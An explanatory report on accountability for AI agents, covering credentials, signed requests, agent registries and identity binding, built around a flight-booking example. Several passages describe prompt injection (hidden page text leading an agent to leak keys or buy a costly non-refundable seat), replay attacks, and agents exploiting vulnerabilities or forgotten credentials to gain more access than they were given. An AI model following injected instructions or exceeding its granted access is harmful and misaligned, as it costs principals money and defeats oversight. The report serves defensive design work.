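# Accountability protocols for AI agents: authentication, monitoring and enforcement

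## What accountability for an AI agent means

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works toward a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser, a payment service, a company database or another agent. People and companies already use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and arrange bookings, often without anyone checking each step. An accountability protocol is a set of technical and legal arrangements for establishing what an agent did and on whose authority, stopping it, and holding someone responsible for the result.

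Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describe a system that plans, acts, observes the outcome, and then starts again. They do not count software without such a loop as an agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead emphasize that agents make decisions and act "with limited human supervision" toward complex goals. Both features make accountability harder. The loop means that nobody wrote down the agent's actions in advance, and with limited supervision, nobody may have watched them either.

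### The flight case and its parties

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, motivates its proposal with an example. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user receives a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. To ask for a refund, the user would need to know which of the three agents was at fault, but they have no way to find out. The facts given in the example are consistent with any of the three being at fault.

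The *principal* is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. Here the traveler is the principal of one agent, and the agency and the airline are the principals of theirs. The *developer* builds the model or the agent. The *deployer* puts it into use and sets its tools and limits. One party can hold several of these roles. A traveler who installs an open-source agent is both principal and deployer, while a traveler who subscribes to a travel assistant is only the principal, and the company running the assistant is the deployer. The *receiving service* is the website, program or other agent that gets an agent's request and must decide whether to serve it. The agency's agent is a receiving service when the traveler's agent sends it a request, and it then sends its own request to the airline.

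The agency's agent fits two definitions. Kühlewind and Birkholz define a sub-agent as any agent that another agent calls, which makes the agency's agent a sub-agent of the traveler's. Reid and colleagues use the term "counterparty agent" for an agent that a different principal operates, which also describes the agency's agent. A sub-agent has part of the traveler's authority and must stay within it, whereas a counterparty is a seller and can offer whatever the agency likes. Whether the agency's agent did anything wrong may depend on which description is right.

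### Accountability, auditability, auditing and monitoring

The position paper *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the goal of enabling an auditor to determine whether the system followed policy and who is responsible for any breach. *Auditability* is the system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do that. *Auditing* is the process of reconstructing events, checking them against the rules and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

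The distinction explains why a very large log can be nearly useless. When an auditor checks a rule against a record, Nian and colleagues allow three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. One missing field is enough to produce the third result. Suppose a rule required the traveler's agent to get the traveler's approval for any fare above $400. If the log holds every message but has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule.

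Accountability can also fail because a rule is too vague to check. Nian and colleagues confine their framework to rules that a machine can check, which excludes "book a cheap flight". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online identity standards body OpenID Foundation, contrasts agents with older software, in which a click on a button clearly shows the user's intent and an auditor can find it later. An agent has to work out the scope of its authority from free text, images or a voice message. Even with a perfect record of the flight booking, people could therefore still disagree about what "cheap" meant.

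*Monitoring* happens while the agent acts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes it as watching AI systems for signs of risky behavior and intervening before they cause harm. A monitor can check inputs, outputs, internal computations or hardware. A good one might have paused the business-class purchase. But if it had missed the purchase, or raised an alarm that nobody read, the traveler would still not know which of the three agents went wrong. An audit record can settle that dispute, but it comes too late to save the fare. Nian and colleagues add that monitoring and blocking create work for auditors, because blocked actions still need an explanation and allowed ones still need a trace.

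### The questions a full system must answer

Nian and colleagues give their auditor five questions: what the agent did, under what circumstances, whether the action broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have tampered with the record. Together, the answers form a verdict. A full system of accountability also needs someone with the power to stop the agent and someone who bears the consequences.

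1. Which agent acted? The answer has several levels. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the agent that a deployer configures from it, the running copy, and the authority that a person has lent to it. The name of the model would not pick out the copy that handled this booking.
2. Who answers for it? Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from finding the agent at fault, because investigators may identify the agent and still be unable to trace it to a person or company.
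3. What was it allowed to do? In the flight case this covers the price, the cabin and the right to accept a fare without refunds.
4. What did it do? The purchase is only part of the answer. The wording that each agent passed on to the next matters as much, and so do any cheaper offers it turned down.
5. Who could have stopped it? The traveler cannot cancel the ticket, so any useful stop had to come before the sale.
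6. Who pays, or faces a sanction? If nobody settles this, the traveler pays by default.

A receiving service can answer some of these questions before it serves a request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines *authenticated delegation* as a way for third parties to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. This does much to answer the first three questions but does not help with the other three.

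There is some disagreement about whether the accountable party must be a human or a company. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability, which deter employees, do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. A human agent owes a principal duties of loyalty and care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the law must place these duties elsewhere, such as on the deployer. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators also tend to hold deployers responsible, though practitioners in the study described how hard it is for deployers to keep human oversight of every agent.

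*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes another view, arguing that the law will need the option of holding agents themselves to account, in addition to their principals or instead of them. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's acts to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as something with stable goals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) attributes two similar options to Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh: tie each agent to a legally responsible human, or give the agent legal personhood and assets that can satisfy a judgment. Agents currently have no legal personhood, so someone other than an agent will have to answer for the flight. Both options require people to tell one agent from another, which ordinary logins do poorly.

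### Why ordinary logins and logs fall short

A login connects an account to a person, and a log records what the account did. This works fairly well as long as one person uses one account.

Agents often use their users' accounts, and South warns that their actions are frequently indistinguishable from those of the users. If the traveler's agent signs in to the booking agency with the traveler's password, the agency's log will show the traveler buying a business-class ticket. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that a program sends to gain access. A shared key is worse for accountability than a borrowed password because it doesn't identify anyone in particular. Even an agent with its own identity causes this problem if it serves several people at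 once, unless someone records whom it was serving on each task.

A deployer can also run thousands of copies of one agent configuration at the same time, and a copy may finish its work within seconds. A copied key or model has no mark that distinguishes it from the original. Investigators can't rely on running the agent again to see what it did, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. They may therefore be unable to recover anything that nobody recorded at the time.

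Delegation to sub-agents can also leave gaps in the audit trail. Nian and colleagues describe an agent A that hands a task to an agent B, whose third-party add-on calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log shows B's call, but not that A started the task or that B's add-on was selected at runtime. Reid and colleagues point out that sub-agents may keep running after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agent behavior, finds that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers.

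Sometimes a harm may have no single culprit because it results from many steps that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. The flight could have been booked this way if the traveler's agent asked for a cheap seat on Friday, the agency's agent gave the date more weight than the price, and the airline's agent offered the last one that day, which was in business class.

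Each company's logs, accounts and monitoring also cover only its own systems and are not linked to other companies' by default. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that traditional logs typically record only the event, such as "payment executed", without the instruction or approval behind it. The traveler would have to collect records from the agency, the airline and whoever deployed the first agent, quite possibly in three formats with no common reference number. Any of those parties might owe the refund.

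Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is to solve. Reid and colleagues hold that mature standards can already link an agent to its principal when one organization governs all the agents. Otsuka and colleagues call the gaps in agent identity structural and doubt that engineering alone will close them. They disagree much less about agents that work across organizations, where Reid and colleagues also find no shared identity or audit system to rely on. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to tie those actions to human authorization. Their first project was limited to agents inside enterprises, so it doesn't cover the flight case.

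### Keys, signatures, hashes, certificates and tokens

Most of the proposed repairs rely on a handful of cryptographic tools, all of them older than AI agents.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct two documents that share a hash. Hashes help protect a log when each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, because a later edit to one entry then breaks the links after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute those links, so the chain protects best when an outsider keeps a copy of a recent hash.

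A *key pair* consists of two matching numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner can give to anyone. The owner can use the private key to compute a *digital signature* for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If the airline's agent signs its offer, nobody can later alter the fare in the record without invalidating the signature, and the airline will find it hard to deny that the offer came from its agent. The signature does not show that the contents are true or that the traveler wanted the ticket.

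A public key does not by itself identify its owner. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an issuer that others trust, that the key belongs to a named party, usually until a stated date. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, requires such a link between an agent's name and a key, because any program can present a name. The program must prove that it controls the key linked to that name.

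A *token* is a small piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to gain access. Kühlewind and Birkholz print a sample token with fields for the issuer, the agent, the calendar service that should accept the token, the permission to write to the calendar, the expiry time, and a chain that runs from the user to the agent. OAuth, the standard behind many screens that ask whether an app may use an account, specifies how programs obtain and deliver tokens.

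Anyone who holds a *bearer token* can use it. Other tokens are tied to a private key and need a fresh signature at each use, so a thief who copies one cannot use it without the key. A fixed API key is a bearer secret that typically stays valid for a long time and conveys no identity, and Kasselman and colleagues advise against using one for agents.

A valid token restricts an agent only as precisely as the issuer defined its permissions. If the traveler's agent had carried a token that allowed it to book flights with no limit on price, cabin or refund terms, the agency and the airline could have verified every signature and still sold the business-class seat.

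## How an agent proves which agent it is

Before an agent can prove its identity, someone has to decide what the identity belongs to. In the flight case, it could belong to the language model, the running copy of the model that handled the booking, or a sub-agent that copy launched to compare fares. It could also belong to the *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls.

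Mixing these up leads to bad decisions. If the airline blocks the model after a complaint, it also turns away every other company's agent that runs on that model. Blocking the running copy achieves nothing, because that copy finished its work soon after the sale and the next one will have the same faults. If the sub-agent used the credential of the agent that launched it, the airline's records show a single buyer, so an investigator cannot tell which agent chose business class.

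NHIMG, which publishes a journal on non-human identities, recommends separate identities for the harness, the agent instance and the human who made the request. In its comments to NIST, the digital identity company Spruce Systems (2026) instead separates a lasting identity, which auditors need, from short-lived capabilities that cover one task or session. A booking agent could then keep one name for years, while its permission to book a particular seat would expire within minutes. In NIST's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues had asked what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether the metadata should change from task to task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries.

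### From a name to a credential

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes in detail one way for an agent to prove its identity. It combines existing standards into a model called an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) and proposes no new protocol. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has since adopted the draft as its own work, though adoption does not make it a standard. By September 9, 2026, a successor named draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced the July version.

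Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a *workload*, which in this field means a piece of software running to do some job. The language model is a separate service that the agent uses, so the identity belongs to the software around the model. Two agents that run on the same model have different identities, and each has to authenticate itself to the model's provider just as it does to the airline. As a result, an agent's identifier may not show which model made a decision. The minimum audit record in the July text on the IETF's website (2026) has a field for the agent's identifier but none for the model.

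AIMS is a stack in which each layer relies on those below it. Identifiers are at the bottom, followed by credentials, credential provisioning, and authentication. Authorization, monitoring and policy come above these. One product can supply all the layers, or a company can spread them over several systems.

Each agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier, a structured name that is unique within a *trust domain*. A trust domain is roughly the set of systems that rely on the same issuer of identities. The most established names of this kind come from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which many companies already use for ordinary software. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain and a path. The agency's agent might have the agency as its trust domain and "booking/sales-agent" as its path. The name must stay the same for the lifetime of the identity, since permissions,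 delegations and audit records all refer to it. How precisely it identifies an agent depends on how finely the deployer divides the paths. If a thousand copies share "booking/sales-agent", the airline can recognize the agency's sales agent but cannot tell which copy called.

The agent also needs a credential that links this name to a key. The process that Kasselman and colleagues describe runs roughly as follows:

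1. The deployer's platform starts a copy of the agent.
2. A provisioning component collects evidence about the copy and its surroundings, such as which software is running, where that software came from, how someone configured it and which machine it is on.
3. The component compares the evidence with the deployer's own policy.
4. If the evidence passes, the component issues a credential that binds the agent's name to a key and states when the credential expires.
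5. Before that time, the component checks again and issues a new credential.

The draft's term for the second and third steps is *posture assessment*. The outcome can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which name the credential carries, what kind it is and how long it lasts. For example, an agent might get a one-day credential on a locked-down server but a ten-minute one on an employee's laptop.

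Kasselman and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe a particular check. The evidence may be a software measurement signed by a security chip, or only the operator's assertion that all is well. Two companies with very different standards can therefore issue credentials that look alike to the airline. A credential may carry the evidence, but the draft does not require this. The lack of a required check matters little inside one company, where the same people set the policy and rely on the result, but it matters a good deal between the agency and the airline. The airline would have to ask how the agency checks its agents or specify the checks in their contract.

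The fifth step, *rotation*, limits the damage from theft. If credentials last an hour, a thief who copies one along with its key has at most an hour to use them. SPIFFE systems also generate a new key pair for each credential, so an old key soon becomes useless. Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, which is hard to manage when thousands of agents start and stop all day. But the issuer must keep running, because an agent that cannot renew its credential soon cannot authenticate.

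### Bearer secrets and proof of possession

Suppose the airline gives the agency a fixed API key for its booking system. The agency's agent sends the key itself with every request, and the airline's software compares it with a stored value. Every system that handles a request therefore has access to the whole key. If a debugging log at either company saves it, anyone who reads the log can book flights as the agency, and the airline can't tell from its records which bookings the agency's agent made.

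An agent can instead use a credential tied to a private key and prove that it holds the key by signing each request. This is called *proof of possession*. The airline checks the signature and whether it trusts the credential's issuer. Someone who reads the log finds only an old signature, which is not valid for a new request.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern", meaning a common solution that reliably causes trouble. The keys are bearer secrets that identify nobody, and they are hard to replace. Every program that uses a key has to switch at the same time or lose access, so companies tend to put off replacing it. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* adds that an API key generally opens all of a service's functions, so a company can't let an agent search fares without also letting it buy tickets. The post also reports that people often leave keys unprotected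 in configuration files, notes and logs. People keep using long-lived keys because they are often the quickest way to get an agent working.

The draft is less strict than the word "antipattern" suggests, since one of the SPIFFE credential formats it allows is a short-lived bearer token. An agent may also exchange its main credential for a different one when an older system accepts nothing else. NIST points to Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an OAuth extension that ties each token to a key.

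The private key can still leak. A deployer can keep it in a security chip or an isolated part of the processor, which is designed to let software request signatures without reading the key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this where the hardware allows it but do not require it, so many keys will be stored in ordinary memory.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Under the draft, the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials or to any that its tools need. This rule protects the credentials from *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. If an API key were in the model's context, a hotel listing could contain a line telling the model to include the key in its next message, and the model might comply.

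The harness makes it possible to keep the key separate from the model. The model only describes a call, such as booking a certain flight at a certain fare. The harness turns this description into a request, adds the credential and the signature, and sends it. Because the model never has the key, no prompt from an attacker can make the model disclose it.

Keeping credentials out of the model's context is harder on a personal computer. People often run agents under their own user accounts so that the agents can edit documents or write code, and NIST notes that such setups encourage storing fixed credentials in local files. An agent that can open files and run commands may read one of those files, which brings the credential into the model's context. NIST's suggestions include a hardened harness or a sandbox, a closed-off environment that gives the agent only the files and programs it needs.

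A user can also undo the separation by giving the agent a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, has a feature that lets a running agent ask the user for more input. An agent could use it to ask whether the traveler minds a stopover, but it could also ask for the traveler's password, and a traveler in a hurry may well type it in. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

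The rule protects the key but does little to prevent its misuse. A model influenced by a hidden instruction can still request a harmful call, and the harness will sign it like any other.

### Mutual TLS and signed requests

An agent with a credential can present it while it sets up a connection, or within each message it sends. Many deployments do both.

The connection method builds on TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Normally only the website presents a certificate. In *mutual TLS* both sides present one, and each proves during the opening exchange that it has the matching private key. The airline can then attribute everything that arrives over the connection to the agency's agent without checking a signature on each request. An outsider who copies a message cannot send it over another connection under the agent's name.

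The connection often ends before it reaches the program that makes the decision. Large services put other machines in front of that program, such as load balancers that spread requests over many servers, or gateways that filter them. The gateway ends the agency's TLS connection and opens a new one to the booking program, which then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The gateway can add a note about who made the original request, but the booking program has to trust that the note is accurate. Kasselman and colleagues list further cases, including cloud platforms where many customers share the same front end and the software behind it has no access to the original connection.

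Signing each message avoids this, because the proof travels with the request through any number of gateways. The draft describes two ways to do it.

A *workload proof token* is a signed statement that the agent attaches to a request. It contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's credential. It can also include a hash of another token, such as one that authorizes a single transaction, to bind the proof of identity to that permission. The format also works outside the web, for example in the messaging systems companies use to pass jobs between programs.

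*HTTP Message Signatures*, an existing web standard, lets an agent sign the request itself. Under the WIMSE rules, the agent signs the method (whether it wants to read or submit something), the path, a hash of the message body, and its credential. If someone changes a flight booking from economy to business class in transit, the hash no longer matches and the airline can reject the request. The airline can sign its replies the same way.

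The agent has to sign the server's name separately, because the component that covers the path does not include it. If the agent leaves the name unsigned, someone could forward a booking that the agent sent to the airline's test system to the live one. If both systems accept the agent's credential, the signature would still be valid and the traveler would have a real ticket.

Signed messages also have a weakness that mutual TLS largely avoids. A signature remains valid when someone copies the whole message, so an attacker who intercepts a signed purchase can send it again without knowing the key, which is called a *replay*. The attacker cannot alter the fare or the passenger, but the traveler could end up paying for two seats. To prevent this, the recipient can require short expiry times, refuse messages meant for someone else, and remember each message's unique number until the message expires.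 The airline needs expiry times so that it doesn't have to store every number forever, and it needs the numbers because an attacker could resend a message before it expires, even if it is valid for only a minute. Kasselman and colleagues require implementers to consider the risk of replay but let them choose the remedy.

### Agents that a website has never met

So far the agency and the airline have known each other and could agree on which issuers to trust before the first request. But a public website gets requests from many agents, most of them run by companies it has no arrangement with, and it has no basis for trusting a name from a trust domain it has never encountered.

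Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, addresses this with HTTP Message Signatures. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its web domain, and the agent signs its requests and includes a pointer to that location. The website fetches the key and checks the signature to confirm that the request came from whoever controls the domain. Neither side has to register with the other first. The July text from the IETF describes a similar method for OAuth, in which a program's identifier is a web address where a service can look up an unfamiliar program's details.

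A signature is a clear improvement on the user-agent string, the line of text a visiting program sends to identify itself, which any other program can copy. With signatures, a small shop's website can admit the travel assistant of a company it knows and refuse an imitator. But the check only verifies the domain. Anyone can register a domain in a few minutes and publish a key there, so an unfamiliar domain with a valid signature may belong to a careful start-up or to a fraudster. The website also needs a link from the domain to a person or company that will answer for the agent.

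Signing is also voluntary. A valid signature shows that a particular operator's software sent the request, but an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator would rather not identify it. NIST considers consumer-facing services the harder case for this reason. A business has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves, and some will sign in with a customer's own password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators that would link each agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier.

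### NIST's identity project

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026. Its only two questions on authentication were what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Many of its candidate standards also appear in the IETF draft, including SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP. The candidates also include SCIM, a standard for automatically creating and removing accounts across many systems, which could do the same for agent identities. NIST wants to build a working example in its laboratory from commercial products and publish a guide to it. It lists office work, security analysis and software development within an organization as possible use cases.

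The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for November 10. The session description still referred to the demonstration project as planned.

In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST argued that agents mostly revive old identity problems, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, and that existing standards are the right foundation for solving them. Some readers disagreed in replies to the post. One, from the security company Hushmesh, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organization that runs it, including those of its administrators and its handling of keys. When agents from several organizations work together, each has to trust all the others' internal arrangements, and these risks add up. Hushmesh is developing an alternative, so it has an interest in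 the conclusion. Still, the point applies to the IETF draft, where the airline cannot see how strictly the agency checked an agent before issuing its credential. NIST's argument is strongest inside a single enterprise, where its project will start.

Other parts of the US government are also still at the planning stage. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that agencies did not yet have a unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Guidance on tokens in general is further along. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reported in September that NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had completed recommendations on how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity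 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series on agents, followed on October 27. Its title uses the same term for these systems as the IETF draft.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Suppose the agency's agent has a stable name, passed its checks an hour ago, keeps its private key in a security chip and signs every request. While comparing fares, it reads a page containing a hidden instruction to choose the most expensive non-refundable seat. The model follows the instruction, and the harness signs the purchase. The airline checks the name, key, expiry time and signature, and all of them are correct because the request did come from the agency's agent.

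The checks before issuance do not help much here, because they mainly examine the software and the machine, and neither has changed. The attack came through text the agent read later. When the credential expires, the agent will probably pass the same checks and get a new one. The IETF draft does allow the issuer to consider an agent's operational state, so an alarm from a monitor could hold up the renewal, but in that case the monitor has caught the problem. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues put prompt injection under its own heading, separate from identification and authentication.

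An agent can also do harm without an attacker. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions may try many routes to a goal, use tools or data in unexpected ways, and even exploit vulnerabilities or pick up forgotten credentials to gain more access than they were given. When an agent uses such a credential, authentication can mislead the receiving service, because the credential is valid but belongs to someone else. An agent's behavior can also change while its identifier stays the same. If the agency's supplier replaces the model behind "booking/sales-agent", the airline will see the same identifier, but the agent may weigh price against convenience quite differently.

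## Linking an agent to a responsible person or company

A verified signature shows an airline which agent sent a booking, but a traveler who wants a refund needs a person or company to claim it from. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term *identity binding* for authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent, a running copy of the agent, or its actions. The linked party may not be fully responsible for what the agent did, but the link gives an investigator somewhere to start. It does not have to be public.

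Designs for identity binding differ in who vouches for the link, what that party checks, what information the receiving service gets, and who can later connect the agent to its principal's legal name.

| Design | Who vouches | What they check | What the receiving service sees | Who can unmask the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's customer records | The company running the agent | Whatever it asks for at sign-up | Usually the deployer's name | The deployer |
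| Registry | A public agency or industry body | Anything from a self-declaration to an outside assessment | Whether an entry exists, and possibly whose it is | The registry and anyone with access to it |
| Company identifier | An issuer in an international system | The company's legal existence and its authorization of the agent | The company's legal name | Anyone, because the name is visible from the start |
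| Proof of a verified person | An identity authority | Official identity, often with a face check | That a real person stands behind the agent | Nobody, or an authority with legal powers |

### When the deployer vouches

In the simplest arrangement, the company that runs the agent keeps the link in its own customer records. For example, a traveler signs up for a travel assistant with an email address and a payment card, and the assistant books under the company's name. If a booking turns out to be fraudulent, the airline complains to the company, which looks up the account. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's baseline as a stricter version in which leading vendors of identity software register every agent and tie it to a verified person or organization. Otsuka and colleagues also describe "dual-identity credentials", which bind an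 agent to its owner and leave an auditable chain back to a human.

The airline cannot see how carefully the deployer checks its customers, and it depends on the deployer's willingness to disclose a paying customer's name. A deployer that asks only for an email address may have no name to disclose. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) finds a similar gap in newer systems for naming agents, which can show that an agent is valid and where to find it, but not which human is liable. The paper argues that binding each agent to a person or organization is the only workable model for now.

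### Registries and registration rules

A registry gives many services one place to check. The most detailed US proposal is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would let people send agents to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Under the June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the registration would work as follows:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may accept a self-attestation.
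2. The FTC or an independent certification body evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. The platform gives the provider's agents access through a dedicated interface, under FTC rules for verifying that requests really come on a user's behalf.
4. The FTC can deregister a provider that violates its duties to users, and platforms can turn away agents from unregistered providers.

Sen. Warner's draft bill would register providers of AI agents, although his office calls it a registry for "trusted AI agents" (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). An entry would identify the company behind an agent but not the particular agent. Warner introduced the bill on July 21, and it was before a Senate committee when the law firm DWT (2026) analyzed it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

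Estonia's plan covers individual agents. In June its prime minister backed "AI ID codes", and ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reported that people should be able to limit an agent, for example, to viewing data or to a certain sum of money. By October the plan was much smaller, and according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), at first only individuals could register agents, and only one each. Authorities could look up an agent's code in a shared register to find out whom it was acting for.

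Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and advised ministries not to approve the draft. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told the broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need authentication and signatures about as strong as those of the national ID card. This objection seems right, since another program could copy a code used without authentication. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline.

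In June, China published seven national standards for connecting agents, including a unified framework for managing their identities (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The standards are guidance, according to an article on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网, 2026, *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*). Argentina is drafting a law to register businesses made up of agents as "non-human corporations", but CPO Magazine reports that the law would not require an ID for each agent.

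New York already has a registration rule in force for AI developers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to register by January 1, 2027 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Because the rule covers developers, an entry for OpenAI would not reveal who ran a booking agent on one of its models. *How to Count AIs* proposes a registry of legal entities for agents. It argues that voluntary adoption will be insufficient and that the law should mandate registration.

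US intelligence agencies have a narrower plan for their own networks. On August 10, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said the government may need digital "birth certificates" for AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Cossa said agencies used to give users and devices as little access as possible, whereas an agent gets everything it needs to operate independently. Agencies would use a common identity to decide what each agent may do. Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the fall. The proposal avoids most of the privacy problem because the government would be identifying agents on its own systems, but it would not help a private website identify a stranger's agent.

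### Extending company identifiers to agents

Many companies already have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an official code unique to each company or other legal entity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, says LEIs appear in regulatory reporting in more than 100 jurisdictions. Because anyone can copy an LEI, GLEIF developed the verifiable LEI (vLEI), which puts the code in a digitally signed credential. Identity Week reports that a recipient can trace the credential back to GLEIF.

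GLEIF wants to extend this chain to agents. As GLEIF describes it, an agent would carry machine-readable proof of the organization it acts for, the authority that organization has given it, and the limits of that authority. In the flight case, the airline could check the credentials linking the agent to the agency and the agency to GLEIF, even without any previous contact with the agency. It would learn the agency's legal name and that the agency had authorized the agent to buy tickets up to, say, $2,000.

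Using vLEIs for agents is still mostly a proposal, and GLEIF has an interest in promoting its own system. An August paper from GLEIF (2026) explores how the identifiers could support payments by agents. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes Project Aperta, a prototype for sharing financial data, for which GLEIF named agents only as a possible further use. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft from October 30, proposes attaching the identifiers to a protocol for agents. The system also helps little at the traveler's end of the booking, because an ordinary traveler has no LEI.

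### Proving that a person exists without naming them

A *proof of personhood* lets a service verify that a real, distinct person is behind an account or agent without learning who that person is. An airline could use one to limit a promotional fare to one ticket per person. But the proof alone would not help the airline identify a customer whose agent had committed fraud.

He and colleagues describe a Chinese system that adds a way to find the person. For an individual, it works like this:

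1. The person opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app redirects them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry's service checks the person's identity and face. It sends SIC a confirmation and a *pairwise reference*, a number that stands for this person only in dealings with SIC. Any other organization would receive a different number for the same person.
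3. The person installs SIC's connector software where the agent runs and registers the agent's public key. SIC issues a credential that links the key to a pseudonym for the person.
4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that it belongs to a verified person. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it, but never receives the name or the pairwise reference.
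5. After an incident, a legal authority compels SIC to hand over the reference for that agent. It then compels the ministry to match the reference to a name.

He and colleagues call this *split-knowledge binding*. The ministry knows the person and SIC knows the agent, but neither knows both, so a thief who breaks into only one database cannot link the person to the agent. The airline does not have the person's name, so it cannot leak or sell it. For companies, the system checks business registration data instead, since company identities are largely public.

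Both agencies belong to the same state, and nothing technical stops an authority that can compel both from recovering a name. An alternative is to split the secret cryptographically among several parties, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to recover it. He et al. concede that this would resist abuse better, but object that managing the keys at national scale would be difficult and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway.

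The system's architect and staff of institutions involved in running it were among those who wrote the paper, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. They wrote before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so the paper has no figures on use or on how often authorities unmask people. The law at the time did not require binding, though services could refuse agents without it.

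### The dispute over privacy

He et al. argue that someone harmed by an agent can get a legal remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a specific person or company. A service can monitor everything an agent does and still not know whom to sue. A bad reputation may warn future customers, but it doesn't compensate people already harmed, and no preventive measure catches everything. The argument covers actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, so it doesn't justify identifying the person behind every fare search.

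The digital identity consultant Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, accepts that identification can help settle liability but worries that shared identifiers could let services connect a person's activities across different parts of life. These connections could reveal more than ordinary web tracking does, because a task delegated to an agent can include the person's goals and limits. Flanagan's example is a traveler who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

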